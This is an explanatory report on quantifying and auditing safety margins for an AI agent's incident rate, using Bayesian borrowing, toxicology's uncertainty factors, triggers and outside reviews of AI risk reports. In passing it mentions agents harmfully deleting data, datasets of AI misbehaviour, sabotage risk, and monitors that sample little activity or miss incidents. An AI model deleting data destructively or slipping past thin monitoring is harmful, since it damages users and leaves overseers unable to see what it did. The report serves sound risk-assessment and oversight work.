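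A more practical objection is that t = 0.9 looks precise but may be little better than a guess. Salako and Muhammad accept that the probabilities remain hard to choose, and suggest letting assessors give a range for each instead of a single number. The developer can also work backwards, as it did for missed reports, to find the lowest t that gives 95% confidence with its 20,000 clean runs. That value is 0.76, so a reviewer only has to judge whether a t that high is plausible. Salako and colleagues add that assessors must choose the form of their prior statements from the evidence alone, and call it "unethical and dangerous" to pick the form that gives the best result.

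The basic theorem also assumes that runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, argue that assessors can build their doubts about independence into the calculation. Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. In the extreme case, every run after the first failure also fails. Assessors can then conclude from a failure-free record only that the failures haven't started, and a longer record is hardly better evidence than a short one.

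Suppose the invented developer, with t = 0.9, thinks there is a 5% chance that its incidents cluster. Its confidence after 20,000 clean runs is 93% instead of 98%, and after 200,000 it falls to 71%. Salako and Zhao showed that any such doubt eventually makes confidence fall as clean runs accumulate, unless the system might have no faults, which is hard to argue for an AI agent. A few isolated incidents can leave an assessor more confident than a clean record would, because they are evidence against clustering.

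The developer can reduce this doubt by starting each run of its agent in a fresh environment, with no memory of earlier runs. Independence is most plausible when a system and its surroundings return to the same state between tasks, and such an agent comes closer to this than one that keeps its files and notes.

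## Setting the size of the margin and revising it

The hypothetical developer's best estimate, based on its own clean record and the competitor's adjusted one, is 4.1 incidents per 100,000 runs. The developer applies a margin to this estimate and compares the result with its limit of 10 per 100,000. Four common ways of setting the margin give very different results because each accounts for different uncertainties.

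### Four ways to set a margin

The simplest way to set the margin is to take an upper percentile of the posterior. The 95th percentile is 8.6 in 100,000, which is about twice the best estimate but within the developer's limit. This margin usually narrows as data accumulate. It covers chance variation in the two records and the uncertainty the developer built into its prior. It doesn't cover anything the posterior leaves out, such as the effect of an upgrade planned for next month.

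The developer can instead multiply its figure by a separate factor for each remaining doubt. The EU code's three grounds for a margin are a natural starting list. Suppose the developer allows a factor of 1.5 for the upgrade, 1.25 for error in its estimate of how many incidents its monitors miss, and 2 for an approval step that may work less well with real customers than in tests. It believes each true correction has only a 5% chance of exceeding its factor. Multiplying the 8.6 by all three gives 32 in 100,000, more than three times the limit. A reviewer can examine and dispute each factor separately, but the margin doesn't allow for any doubt that nobody listed.

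Insurance accounting separates the best estimate from the margin. Under IFRS 17, the international standard for insurance contracts, an insurer adds a charge for bearing uncertainty to its expected claims and discloses the corresponding confidence level. The insurer can set this charge at the cost of holding enough capital for a very bad year. Suppose the developer's customers will make 100,000 runs next year, and its insurer would pay $180,000 per incident, as in the earlier example. Expected claims are about $735,000. A once-in-200-years bad year would have about 15 incidents, so the insurer needs nearly $2 million in capital beyond its expected claims. If that capital costs 6% a year, the charge is about $118,000, or 16% of expected claims.

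A 16% charge raises the best estimate to only 4.7 in 100,000, and there is a 32% chance that the true rate is higher. The charge can be this small because the insurer's capital covers the losses in a bad year. An AI developer can copy the layout, but a charge this small is suitable only for harm that money can repair.

The last method starts from the costs of the two possible errors. Let P be the probability that the true rate is above the limit, C_release the cost of releasing an agent that is over the limit, and C_delay the cost of holding back one that is under it. The expected cost of releasing is P × C_release, and the expected cost of waiting is (1 − P) × C_delay. Releasing is the cheaper choice when

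P < C_delay / (C_delay + C_release)

If a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay, P has to be below 5% to justify release, which means the 95th percentile has to be under the limit. Anyone who uses a 95% bound for this decision has in effect accepted that ratio. The invented developer's P is 2.3%, so it could release at any ratio up to about 43 to 1. That may be enough for damage to one customer's files, but it looks low for harm to many people who never agreed to the risk. When many people could be harmed, the developer also shouldn't be the only one to choose the ratio.

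| Method | Result for the developer | Doubts it covers | Doubts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the posterior | 8.6 in 100,000 | chance variation and errors included in the prior | later changes and anything missing from the prior |
| Factors on top of the percentile | 32 in 100,000 | each doubt on the list | doubts nobody listed |
| Insurance-style charge | 4.7 in 100,000 | the cost of financing bad years | harm that money can't repair |
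| Relative cost of the errors | release if the ratio is below 43 to 1 | the consequences of a wrong decision | anything missing from P |

### When the reference class is wrong

None of these methods protects the developer if the competitor's record was the wrong one to borrow. Moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile doesn't help much, because both come from the same distribution. A cost ratio has the same weakness, since the developer calculates P from that distribution too.

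The developer can at least calculate how much doubt about the competitor's record would change its decision. If that record is irrelevant, the developer has only its own 20,000 clean runs, and with a flat prior the chance that its rate is above the limit is 13.5% instead of 2.3%. The overall chance is a weighted average of the two, and it passes 5% when the record is more than about 24% likely to be irrelevant. A reviewer who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the two agents fail for different reasons should therefore reject the 95% claim, even if the developer calculated the 8.6 correctly.

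Using the highest bound from all the candidate reference classes protects the developer against choosing badly among them, but not against all of them being poor matches. The developer can reduce that risk only by accumulating more exposure of its own.

### Tenfold factors in toxicology

Since the 1950s, toxicologists have set safety margins using animal data, because they can't ethically test a poison on people. They find the highest dose with no observed harm in animals and traditionally divide it by 100. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces this number to Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration, who chose it arbitrarily. Regulators later explained it as two factors of ten, one because people might be more sensitive than the test animal and the other because the most sensitive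 people might be more sensitive than the typical person by the same factor.

The factor of 100 was originally also meant to cover the possibility that food chemicals are more harmful in combination. By the early 1980s, regulators had stopped relying on it for that, partly because they had so little data on combinations, but they kept the factor at 100. Martin and colleagues found that people still believe it protects against mixtures. An AI developer should therefore write down which uncertainties each factor covers, so that nobody later assumes it covers others.

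Toxicologists can replace part of a safety factor when they have data. In 1994, the UN's International Programme on Chemical Safety split the person-to-person factor of 10 into two factors of about 3.2. One covers differences in how the body absorbs and clears a chemical, and the other covers differences in how strongly it reacts. If measurements justify a factor of only 2 for the first, the person-to-person factor falls to 6.4. Data can also raise a factor. An early analysis of a few medicines and sweeteners suggested overall factors from 1.2 to 7,500.

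*Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the European Food Safety Authority's current position, keeps the factor of 100 but recommends that an international expert group review its basis. It tells assessors to use robust data instead of defaults wherever possible, and allows them to depart from a default if they explain why. It also distinguishes default values, which should be typical, from uncertainty factors, which tend to be cautious. An AI developer could usefully label its inputs the same way.

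The developer could also copy the replacement rule. It might start with a tenfold factor for differences between its own model and the other company's model it is borrowing from, then run both models on the same staged tasks. In the earlier example, such a test gave a correction of 0.83 with an uncertainty factor of 1.7. The developer would then use those two figures instead of the tenfold factor.

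### The World Health Organization's probabilistic version

IPCS's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017) replaces each fixed factor with a probability distribution. Chiu and Slob set out the underlying framework in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (2015). They point out that a single factor often combines up to three things: an adjustment for a known difference, such as body size; variability, meaning real differences between people; and uncertainty, meaning what the analyst doesn't know about the other two.

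An AI developer needs to separate its factors in the same way. If it multiplies a competitor's incident rate by 0.67 because its own safeguards stop more actions, that is an adjustment. Differences in how customers set up the agent are variability, which the developer could measure better with more data but not remove. A factor of 2 meant to cover "differences in use" could be an adjustment, an allowance for variability or an allowance for uncertainty.

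In Chiu and Slob's method, the distributions come from variation across past chemicals. If the ratio between two types of study has varied widely, it is equally uncertain for a new chemical. Data on more past chemicals describe the spread better but don't reduce it, so only data on the new chemical can narrow the range. Similarly, data from more developers describe the spread between developers better, but only a developer's own data can narrow the range for that developer.

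IPCS gives an example from a rat study. The dose that causes a slight effect is uncertain, with a 90% range of 100 to 900 units. The traditional rule divides 100 units by a safety factor of 100, which allows people 1 unit. Dividing 100 units by the 95th percentile of every factor allows only 0.14 units. Combining the distributions gives a dose of 0.81 units, at which there is 95% confidence that at most 1% of people would suffer the effect.

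The traditional answer of 1 is close to 0.81, even though neither tenfold factor is a reliable upper limit. In this example, the 95th percentile is about 14 for the difference between rats and people and 42 for the difference between typical and sensitive people. The combined factor of 100 is nearly sufficient because the two differences are seldom both extreme for the same chemical, and because the calculation starts from a cautious dose.

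Across 16 typical cases, IPCS found that two of the traditional tenfold factors gave 76% to 94% confidence, and that adding a third, for studies shorter than a lifetime, raised this to 94% to 99%. The same factor of 100 gave at least 91% confidence with rats but at most 83% with mice. Toxicologists could measure this because they had decades of paired studies. AI developers have nothing comparable yet, but a company could start by keeping every pre-release estimate and later dividing the observed incident rate by it. After 20 or 30 releases, those ratios would show how large its margin needs to be.

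IPCS suggests giving a separate probability to whether an animal effect is relevant to people at all, because a wider range around the dose doesn't express that doubt. Relying on an irrelevant animal effect is the same kind of error as estimating an incident rate from the wrong reference class.

### Why stacked factors overshoot

Suppose three independent factors each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 1,000, but all three factors are unlikely to be that high at once. The earlier formula for combining uncertainty factors, which takes the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms, gives a 95th percentile for the product of 10 to the power √3, or about 54. An analyst who wants 95% confidence but uses 1,000 gets 99.8% confidence instead.

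In *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, Gaylor and Kodell (2000) applied this reasoning to toxicology by treating the uncertainty factors as random variables. The combined factor depends on each factor's median as well as its upper value. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes an early proposal in which a tenfold factor has a median of about 3. Three such factors have a joint 95th percentile of about 232, because most of that figure is an expected correction and the rest is a margin.

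Shared causes also raise the joint 95th percentile. If the three factors in the first example have a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, it is about 280. If they always rise and fall together, it is the full 1,000.

The same calculation lowers the invented developer's bound from 32 in 100,000 to 12. Its posterior has a median of 3.6 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile about 2.35 times the median. Combining that 2.35 with the factors of 1.5, 1.25 and 2 gives an overall factor of 3.3. The bound is still above the developer's limit, but by much less. This assumes that each doubt is as likely to mean a lower rate as a higher one. If customers can only make the approval step weaker, the developer should include the expected weakening in its best estimate and use the factor only to cover error in the size of that weakening.

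The calculation also shows where better evidence would help most. About half of the uncertainty, measured by the squared logarithms, comes from the posterior and a third from the approval step. Monitoring contributes only 3%, so even a perfect measurement of it would leave the bound at nearly 12. But if the approval step were supplemented with a fixed rule that blocks any deletion until a backup exists, and the rule could be verified, the developer might drop the factor of 2. The bound would then be 9.6, just under the limit.

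The doubts may not be independent, though. A more capable model might write requests that customers approve more readily, so the upgrade could also weaken the approval step. If the two factors are perfectly correlated, the bound is 15 instead of 12. The developer should report both figures unless it has evidence that the causes are separate.

### Caution at every step or only at the end

Some experts would still use a cautious value at each step. Their best argument is that the people who make the estimate often gain from a low one. A fixed cautious default is hard to argue down, so a company that wants a lower figure has to produce data. *Default and Inference Options* describes defaults as a way for organisations to control the decisions they delegate. Defaults used this way need a deliberate bias and a high standard of evidence for departing from them.

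Such defaults don't have to be worst cases. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* proposes judging each default by its scientific plausibility as well as by how well it protects health. Martin and colleagues note that the results of probabilistic methods depend on the distributions the analyst chooses. The difference between 54 and 232 in the previous example came entirely from that choice. An AI developer that has no data on past errors but claims its factors are independent and centred on 1 may just be making another optimistic assumption.

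Supporters of a best estimate with one visible margin reply that adding caution at each step gives uneven protection. The confidence levels of 76% to 99% came from applying the same rule to different cases, and nobody had chosen those differences. Relying only on a cautious bound can also misdirect effort. IPCS describes two chemicals with the same upper bound on risk but very different lower bounds. A regulator who sees both ends of the range might act first on the chemical with the higher lower bound and collect more data on the other.

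Keeping the margin separate from the best estimate also makes it clear who decides what. Analysts can estimate the rate, while the people accountable for the release choose how much risk of error to accept. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, which compares toxicology with structural design, notes that safety factors often make these two judgments hard to tell apart. Later incident counts can also reveal an error in a best estimate more easily than in a figure with a margin added to every input.

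The choice between these two approaches depends mainly on what the developer knows about its errors. If it has recorded how far its past estimates missed, it can calculate a joint percentile and has little reason to multiply upper values. It needs that record to show that the joint percentile's smaller margin is adequate. The hypothetical developer has measured only some of its corrections. It should combine those as distributions and use fixed, published defaults for the rest, such as the effect of an upgrade it hasn't tested. The defaults make the estimate somewhat less precise, but they give the developer a reason to run the missing tests.

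### Harms with no incident rate

A third group would give no numerical rate for harms that have never happened, such as an AI system causing mass deaths. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the main alternative, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. For many current systems, the argument would be that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Experts identify capabilities the model must not have, and tests check for them.

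This approach is attractive because a developer can test a capability today but can't test a tiny probability of catastrophe. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without an event to show from experience alone that it occurs less than once in 10 million years. An estimate that small consists almost entirely of assumptions, and readers may mistake it for a measurement. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, argues that traditional methods mostly fail for smarter-than-human AI. AI companies have benchmarks instead of the decades of failure data and detailed causal models that refineries have. The essay still asks AI companies to state how much risk they think remains, noting that mature industries don't start operations they can't show to be safe enough.

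Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability score measures a source of danger, not the likelihood or severity of harm. The score doesn't show who would misuse the model, against whom, or what would stop them. They also argue that a safety case can't replace a model of how harm would occur. Even the illustrative safety case in Buhl and colleagues' paper needs a probability estimate, because it defines unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

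Nuclear power offers some evidence for quantifying risk early. In 1975, American regulators published the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents. It found that fairly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on. The regulators withdrew their support for parts of the study in 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident later that year followed the pattern it had described. Although the study's numbers were poor, working them out had directed attention to the right kind of failure.

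Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. AI developers can't easily give such guarantees, because nobody fully understands how their models work internally.

A developer should give an incident rate only if the rate can be checked against evidence. File deletions will happen often enough to show whether the invented developer's estimate of 4.1 in 100,000 was reasonable. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the developer may be able to measure individual steps, such as how often a safeguard stops a staged attack, but it has no record against which to check the overall rate it gets by multiplying the steps together. In that case, the decision should be based on capability limits and a structured argument, with numbers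 for the measured steps. If forecasts of the other steps later prove accurate, the case for giving an overall rate will be stronger.

### What one incident changes

If the developer's agent has its first incident on run 20,000, the upper bound from its own record rises from 1.5 to 2.4 in 10,000. The developer then needs 27,400 more runs without another incident to meet its limit using that record alone.

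Borrowing the competitor's record makes the change smaller. The posterior now has a mean of 5.4 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 10.5 in 100,000. The 95th percentile is slightly above the developer's limit, and about 4,000 more runs without an incident would bring it back under. This result is reasonable only if the borrowed record is still relevant. If the incident had a cause that the competitor's agent couldn't have, the developer should give that record less weight or none, which could raise the bound back to the 24 in 100,000 given by the developer's own data.

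The developer shouldn't wait for the calculation before acting. A deletion that shut down a hospital adds no more to the count than one that delayed one customer by an afternoon, but it is a reason to suspend the agent immediately.

### When a change resets the count

The developer should decide in advance which changes to the agent reset the exposure count, because after a long period without incidents the developer will be tempted to call every change minor.

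| Change | What happens to the earlier 20,000 runs |
|---|---|
| New or further-trained model | They count at a discount, or not at all if nobody has compared the two models |
| New tool or permission | They count only for work the agent could already do |
| Safeguard removed | They still count, but every harmful action that only this safeguard stopped now counts as an incident |
| Independent safeguard added | They count in full if customers use the agent as before |
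| Fault repaired after an incident | They count in full, and so does the incident |
| Better monitoring | They count at the old detection probability, and later runs at the new one |

Removing a safeguard can have the largest effect on the estimated incident rate. Suppose the approval step blocked 12 harmful deletions in the 20,000 runs. The developer recorded them as near misses, and the log supported a release with the step in place. Without the step, they would have been incidents, at a rate of 6 in 10,000, so the same log is evidence against a release that removes it.

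For a new model, whether the developer meets its limit may depend on the discount weight applied to the old model's 20,000 clean runs. At a weight of zero, the developer has only the competitor's adjusted record, which gives a bound of 11.8 in 100,000, and it would need about 9,500 clean runs with the new model to meet the limit. At a weight of 0.5, the bound is 9.9 in 100,000 and the developer meets the limit without any new runs. A reviewer should ask for a direct comparison of the two models before accepting that weight. The developer also has to repeat its adjustment of the competitor's rate, because the factor of 0.83 came from comparing the competitor's model with the old one.

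### Allowing for growth between reviews

An agent can change even when its developer doesn't retrain it. Customers write better instructions, connect new tools and assign longer tasks. If the average run grows from 20 actions to 60, and each action carries the same risk, the incident rate per run triples. The developer can account for longer runs by counting exposure in actions or agent-hours, provided it states its limit in the same unit.

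Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). The buffer also allows for some additional training. Once the system's improvement uses up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The timing of the review therefore depends on how much the system has improved as well as on the date.

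A developer can do the same with an incident rate. Suppose staged tests of earlier versions suggest that the rate could grow by up to 50% in six months. To be sure of staying under 10 in 100,000 until a review in six months, the developer needs a bound below 6.7 today. The hypothetical developer's bound of 8.6 is too high, and it would need about 21,000 more clean runs to reach 6.7. Alternatively, it can bring the review forward, since at that rate of growth a bound of 8.6 reaches 10 in a little over two months. A developer that can't get more data can therefore compensate for a small margin with more frequent reviews.

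The 50% figure is an assumption based on a few earlier versions, and a new ability can raise the rate suddenly. The developer should therefore hold a review by the calculated date, or sooner if tests show such a jump.

### Triggers and incident phases

A trigger is an event that requires a specified response, such as pausing new sign-ups or recalculating the bound. The developer should set its triggers before release, when there is no incident yet that it might want to excuse.

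A trigger based on incident counts can go wrong in the same two ways as the release decision: it can stop a system that is safe enough or miss one that isn't. Suppose the developer will pause if it sees two incidents in the next 20,000 runs. If its best estimate of 4.1 in 100,000 is right, it has a 20% chance of pausing unnecessarily. If the true rate is twice the limit, it has a 91% chance of pausing as it should. Raising the threshold to three incidents lowers these chances to 5% and 76%. A short pause does little harm, so two is probably the better threshold here.

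The developer could also recalculate the margin before an incident happens if its monitors catch fewer than 80% of staged incidents, if near misses double, or if database work exceeds the 40% of runs that its estimate assumed. Each of these changes would undermine an input to the margin.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose a broader system for whole types of incident, such as deepfake fraud. They borrow it from the way health agencies classify the stages of an epidemic when case counts are unreliable. A type of incident can be in one of six phases:

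- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has observed a case, which may only mean that detection is poor.
- Rare occurrence: cases are sporadic, and the rate is very low.
- Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use of the systems.
- Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but less often and with less harm.
- Rare and mitigated: controls keep both frequency and severity low.

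The phases are linked to responses ranging from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting, audits and recertification. A high probability of rapid expansion could trigger human review, and persistence checks would flag a type of incident that stays in a worrying phase across several assessments. Fixed rules would apply to critical infrastructure and vulnerable people. A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working.

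Abraham and colleagues used statistical models to try to infer the phases from 75 self-driving car incidents in a public database, and compared the results with the crash reports that California requires. They concluded that such models can't determine a phase by themselves. More than half of the months had no incidents, and reports arrived on average 170 days after the event. They therefore recommend that a panel of experts declare the phase, using the models as one source of evidence.

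The reporting delay also affects anyone who borrows a rate from such a database. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that average, the database contains only about 39% of the incidents from the past six months that will eventually appear in it, so an apparent recent fall in incidents may just reflect late reporting. If a type of incident is growing quickly, last year's rate will be too low for next year, and a developer that borrows it needs a larger margin or a more recent source.

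A developer knows its own exposure and should hear of incidents within days, so it can have the agent pause automatically when the incident count reaches a set threshold, without waiting for a panel to meet. Lifting the pause should require the panel's approval, since a few weeks without incidents are weak evidence that the cause has gone.

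## How an auditor tests the justification

The hypothetical developer's file contains a best estimate of 4.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, a 95% upper bound of 8.6 and a limit of 10. An auditor who took no part in the work has to decide whether the file supports the claim that the agent meets its limit. The auditor should begin with the calculation of the 8.6 bound, because the allowances for the planned upgrade and the approval step, which raised the bound to 12, build on it. If the true bound were just 17% higher than 8.6, the agent would no longer meet its limit.

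### What auditors and actuaries require of an estimate

Financial auditors do similar work when a company reports a figure that nobody can measure yet, such as how much its customers will fail to repay. The international standard for auditing such estimates is ISA 540. According to *ISA 540 (Revised)*, a summary from the International Federation of Accountants, auditors must use at least one of three approaches. They can test how managers made the estimate, develop their own figure or range, or look at what has happened since, up to the date of the audit report.

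An auditor who tests how managers made the estimate examines their methods, significant assumptions and data. *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches*, published by the IAASB, which sets the standard, also covers how managers chose a single figure and what they disclosed about its uncertainty. For the invented developer, the method is the Bayesian update, the significant assumptions are the five corrections and the discount weight, and the data are its logs and the competitor's count.

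The Malta Institute of Accountants' *ISA 540 Revised auditing accounting estimates and disclosures* (2020) explains that auditors who develop their own range need evidence that both ends are reasonable. Otherwise they could make the range wide enough to include whatever the company reported. The standard also forbids them to design tests that favour evidence confirming the estimate. If a developer has recorded no incidents, an auditor therefore has to search for ones it missed.

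In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25 covers credibility procedures, the weighting of own and borrowed experience described earlier. Under this standard, actuaries should borrow only from experience with similar characteristics, and should leave it out if they can't adjust it to fit. They should also consider whether the borrowed record already includes the customer's own data. Where their professional judgment calls for it, they disclose the procedure they used and any material change from the previous one. Under a companion standard, No. 41, the write-up should state the methods, assumptions and data clearly enough for another qualified actuary to appraise the work.

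An AI developer can adopt these rules almost unchanged. Its file should name the borrowed record, explain why it is similar enough, list each correction with its evidence, and give the discount weight. If the developer used a weight of 0.1 in its last estimate and 1 in this one, it should disclose and explain the change.

### Tracing the count to the logs

The auditor first compares the developer's 20,000 runs with a record the company keeps for another purpose, such as billing. Duplicates, staff tests and runs that crashed at login inflate exposure. If 2,500 of the runs are failed logins, the bound rises from 8.6 to 8.9 per 100,000. The developer would still meet its limit with as few as 9,500 valid runs, so modest errors in the count don't matter.

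The bound is much more sensitive to the incident count, because a single missed incident would raise it to 10.5. An auditor reading runs at random would have to read 19,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding that incident. Reading every run in which an incident could have happened is more efficient. If only 1,200 runs issued a command that deleted or overwrote data, the auditor can have people check all of them for harmful deletions. Other kinds of incident need their own searches.

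The auditor also has to check that the list of runs is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an agentic search for its first scan because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. That search missed the fourth incident, which was found only when the company collected transcripts for METR. An outside request for records can therefore improve a count before the reviewer reads them.

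Some activity never reaches a log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report of that name, mentions an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor covered with automated offline monitoring. Comparing the logs with bills or computing costs can reveal such gaps.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers, to make its claims that it had found no concerning incidents more convincing.

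### Planting known events

The developer can measure its detection probability by staging incidents itself, but the result is more convincing if the auditor chooses the incidents and the staff who handle alerts don't know which ones are staged.

The test can be small if the decision doesn't require a precise answer. The developer meets its limit as long as its monitors catch at least 47% of incidents, which is equivalent to fully observing 9,500 runs. To be 95% confident that the true share is above 47%, the auditor needs the monitors to catch at least 14 of 20 planted events.

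A ready-made set of events may not be realistic enough for this test. In 2025, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on MALT, its own dataset of AI misbehavior. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviors in the dataset didn't match the ones Anthropic was monitoring for. METR recommended testing the monitors on incidents people had already identified, or on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

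The auditor also needs to know what share of runs the monitors read. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) recommended raising the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. The commentary on the August report noted that all the cyber incidents happened in a part of Anthropic's operations where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity.

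Suppose the invented developer's monitors read 10% of its 20,000 runs, and nothing else would have revealed an incident. Its clean record then covers only 2,000 runs, and the upper bound on the incident rate from that record alone is 0.15%. If the monitors read 0.2% of runs, the record covers 40 runs and the bound is 7.5%.

### Swapping the borrowed record

The auditor next repeats the calculation with the other records the developer could have used. Rates in the table are per 100,000 runs.

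| Borrowed record | Best estimate | 95% upper bound | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's runs with permission to change or delete data (the developer's choice) | 4.1 | 8.6 | yes |
| All the competitor's runs, with the same corrections | 1.7 | 3.5 | yes |
| Anthropic's first search, at full weight | 2.2 | 4.4 | yes |
| The rate built from factors for sealed security tests | 4.0 | 12.1 | no |
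| None, with the Jeffreys prior | 2.5 | 9.6 | yes |
| None, with a flat prior | 5.0 | 15.0 | no |

The developer can defend its choice against most of the alternatives. Three-quarters of the competitor's runs used an agent that couldn't delete anything, so the bound of 3.5 is too favourable. The security-test rate comes from agents that were instructed to attack, so the bound of 12.1 isn't a fair comparison. An auditor building an independent range would need better evidence before using either figure as an endpoint.

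The last two rows are harder to dismiss because they show that, without a borrowed record, the decision depends on which of two starting priors is used, and neither is clearly right. The developer's case therefore relies on the competitor's record, and the auditor should examine how much weight that record deserves.

### Lowering the weight until the decision changes

The developer gave the competitor's adjusted record full weight. The auditor can reduce the weight until the bound crosses the limit, a method that statisticians call tipping-point analysis. Raising the developer's prior, gamma(3, 53,500), to the power a and adding its 20,000 clean runs gives

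gamma(1 + 2a, 20,000 + 53,500a)

Setting the weight a to 1 gives the developer's own posterior, and setting it to 0 gives the result of a flat prior with no borrowing. The bound reaches 10 in 100,000 when a is about 0.53, so the auditor only has to decide whether a should be above 0.53.

An auditor would have good reason to question a weight above 0.53. By the earlier formula linking weights to the spread between developers, a weight of 0.53 means that most developers' rates are within a factor of roughly 2 of the typical rate. The developer has already corrected for the differences it could measure, which should reduce the spread, but two models from the same company differed by a factor of 2.7 in Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident.

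### Removing one correction at a time

The auditor then removes each of the five corrections to the competitor's rate in turn. Without the correction for missed reports, the bound falls to 7.5, and without the one for the mix of uses, it falls to 6.3. Removing the correction for either the event definition or the model comparison raises it to 9.7. The bound exceeds the limit only when the auditor removes the correction for safeguards, which raises it to 11.3.

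That correction comes from a test in which the developer's safeguards stopped 80 of 100 staged actions and the competitor's stopped 70. If the developer's had stopped 75, the bound would have been just over 10. The decision therefore depends on a difference of five staged actions, and a result of 80 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of 75%. The prior already allows for sampling error in this test, so the bound isn't necessarily wrong. But if the auditor has time to repeat only one test, it should be this one.

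The table brings the tipping points together. Each assumes that everything else stays as the developer had it.

| Input | Developer's value | Value at which the bound reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs of its own | 20,000 | 9,500 |
| Share of its own incidents detected | 100% | 47% |
| Incidents of its own | 0 | 1 |
| Discount weight | 1 | 0.53 |
| Share of the competitor's incidents that the competitor recorded | 83% | 67% |
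| Staged actions its safeguards stopped, out of 100 | 80 | 75 |

Varying one input at a time can make a decision look more secure than it is. If the developer's monitors catch 80% of incidents, the tipping point for its safeguards rises from 75 to 77 out of 100, so the claim would now fail at 76. The auditor should therefore also test plausible combinations of changes, especially when one cause could affect several inputs.

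### Choices that all favour the developer

Each choice in a file may be defensible even if together they push the bound in one direction. Of the invented developer's eight main choices, five lowered its bound: dropping one of the competitor's events, applying the model correction, applying the safeguards correction, giving full weight to the borrowed record and assuming perfect detection. Three raised it: using the narrower reference class, correcting for missed reports and correcting for the mix of uses. If each choice were a coin toss, at least five of the eight would favour the developer 36% of the time. At least seven would do so only 3.5% of the time, so an auditor who found that many would want an explanation.

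This is only a screening test, because real choices aren't coin tosses and one large correction can outweigh several small ones. The auditor should also look for one-sided checking. For example, the developer may have reviewed two logged incidents and reclassified both as near misses, but never reviewed the events it first logged as near misses. Checking only the unwelcome results lowers the count even if every decision is honest.

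Wording can also be slanted. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor should ask for the private version whenever a published figure falls just on the favorable side of a round number.

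The auditor should also check whether the limit has changed. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report. Disclosing the change is good practice, but an auditor would still test the conclusion against the old threshold.

### Comparing the estimate with later events

By the time the auditor finishes, the agent may have made another 5,000 runs. If the developer's best estimate of the incident rate is right, there is an 82% chance that none of these runs will have an incident. If the true rate is twice the acceptable limit, the chance is still 37%, so seeing no incidents would add little support.

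One incident would raise the bound to 9.9, and two would raise it to 11.7. If the auditor had already found a flaw in the safeguards test, even one incident would be a reason to withhold approval. Near misses can provide earlier evidence because they are more common. If the developer's model of how harm occurs implies five near misses in 5,000 runs and 15 happen, some part of that model is probably wrong.

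### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The reports argue that catastrophic risk is low and don't estimate incident rates, but METR's reviews are the most detailed public examples of outsiders testing an AI developer's justification.

The most instructive example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating scientific research, because it couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked to judge whether modest improvements to the model's tools could enable it to replace such a researcher within three months.

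The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Even if every employee had chosen it, the probability could still have been 40%, which is far too high to support a conclusion of "very low" risk. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. It also criticised the survey's title and wording, which could have led people to understate the model's abilities. It doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

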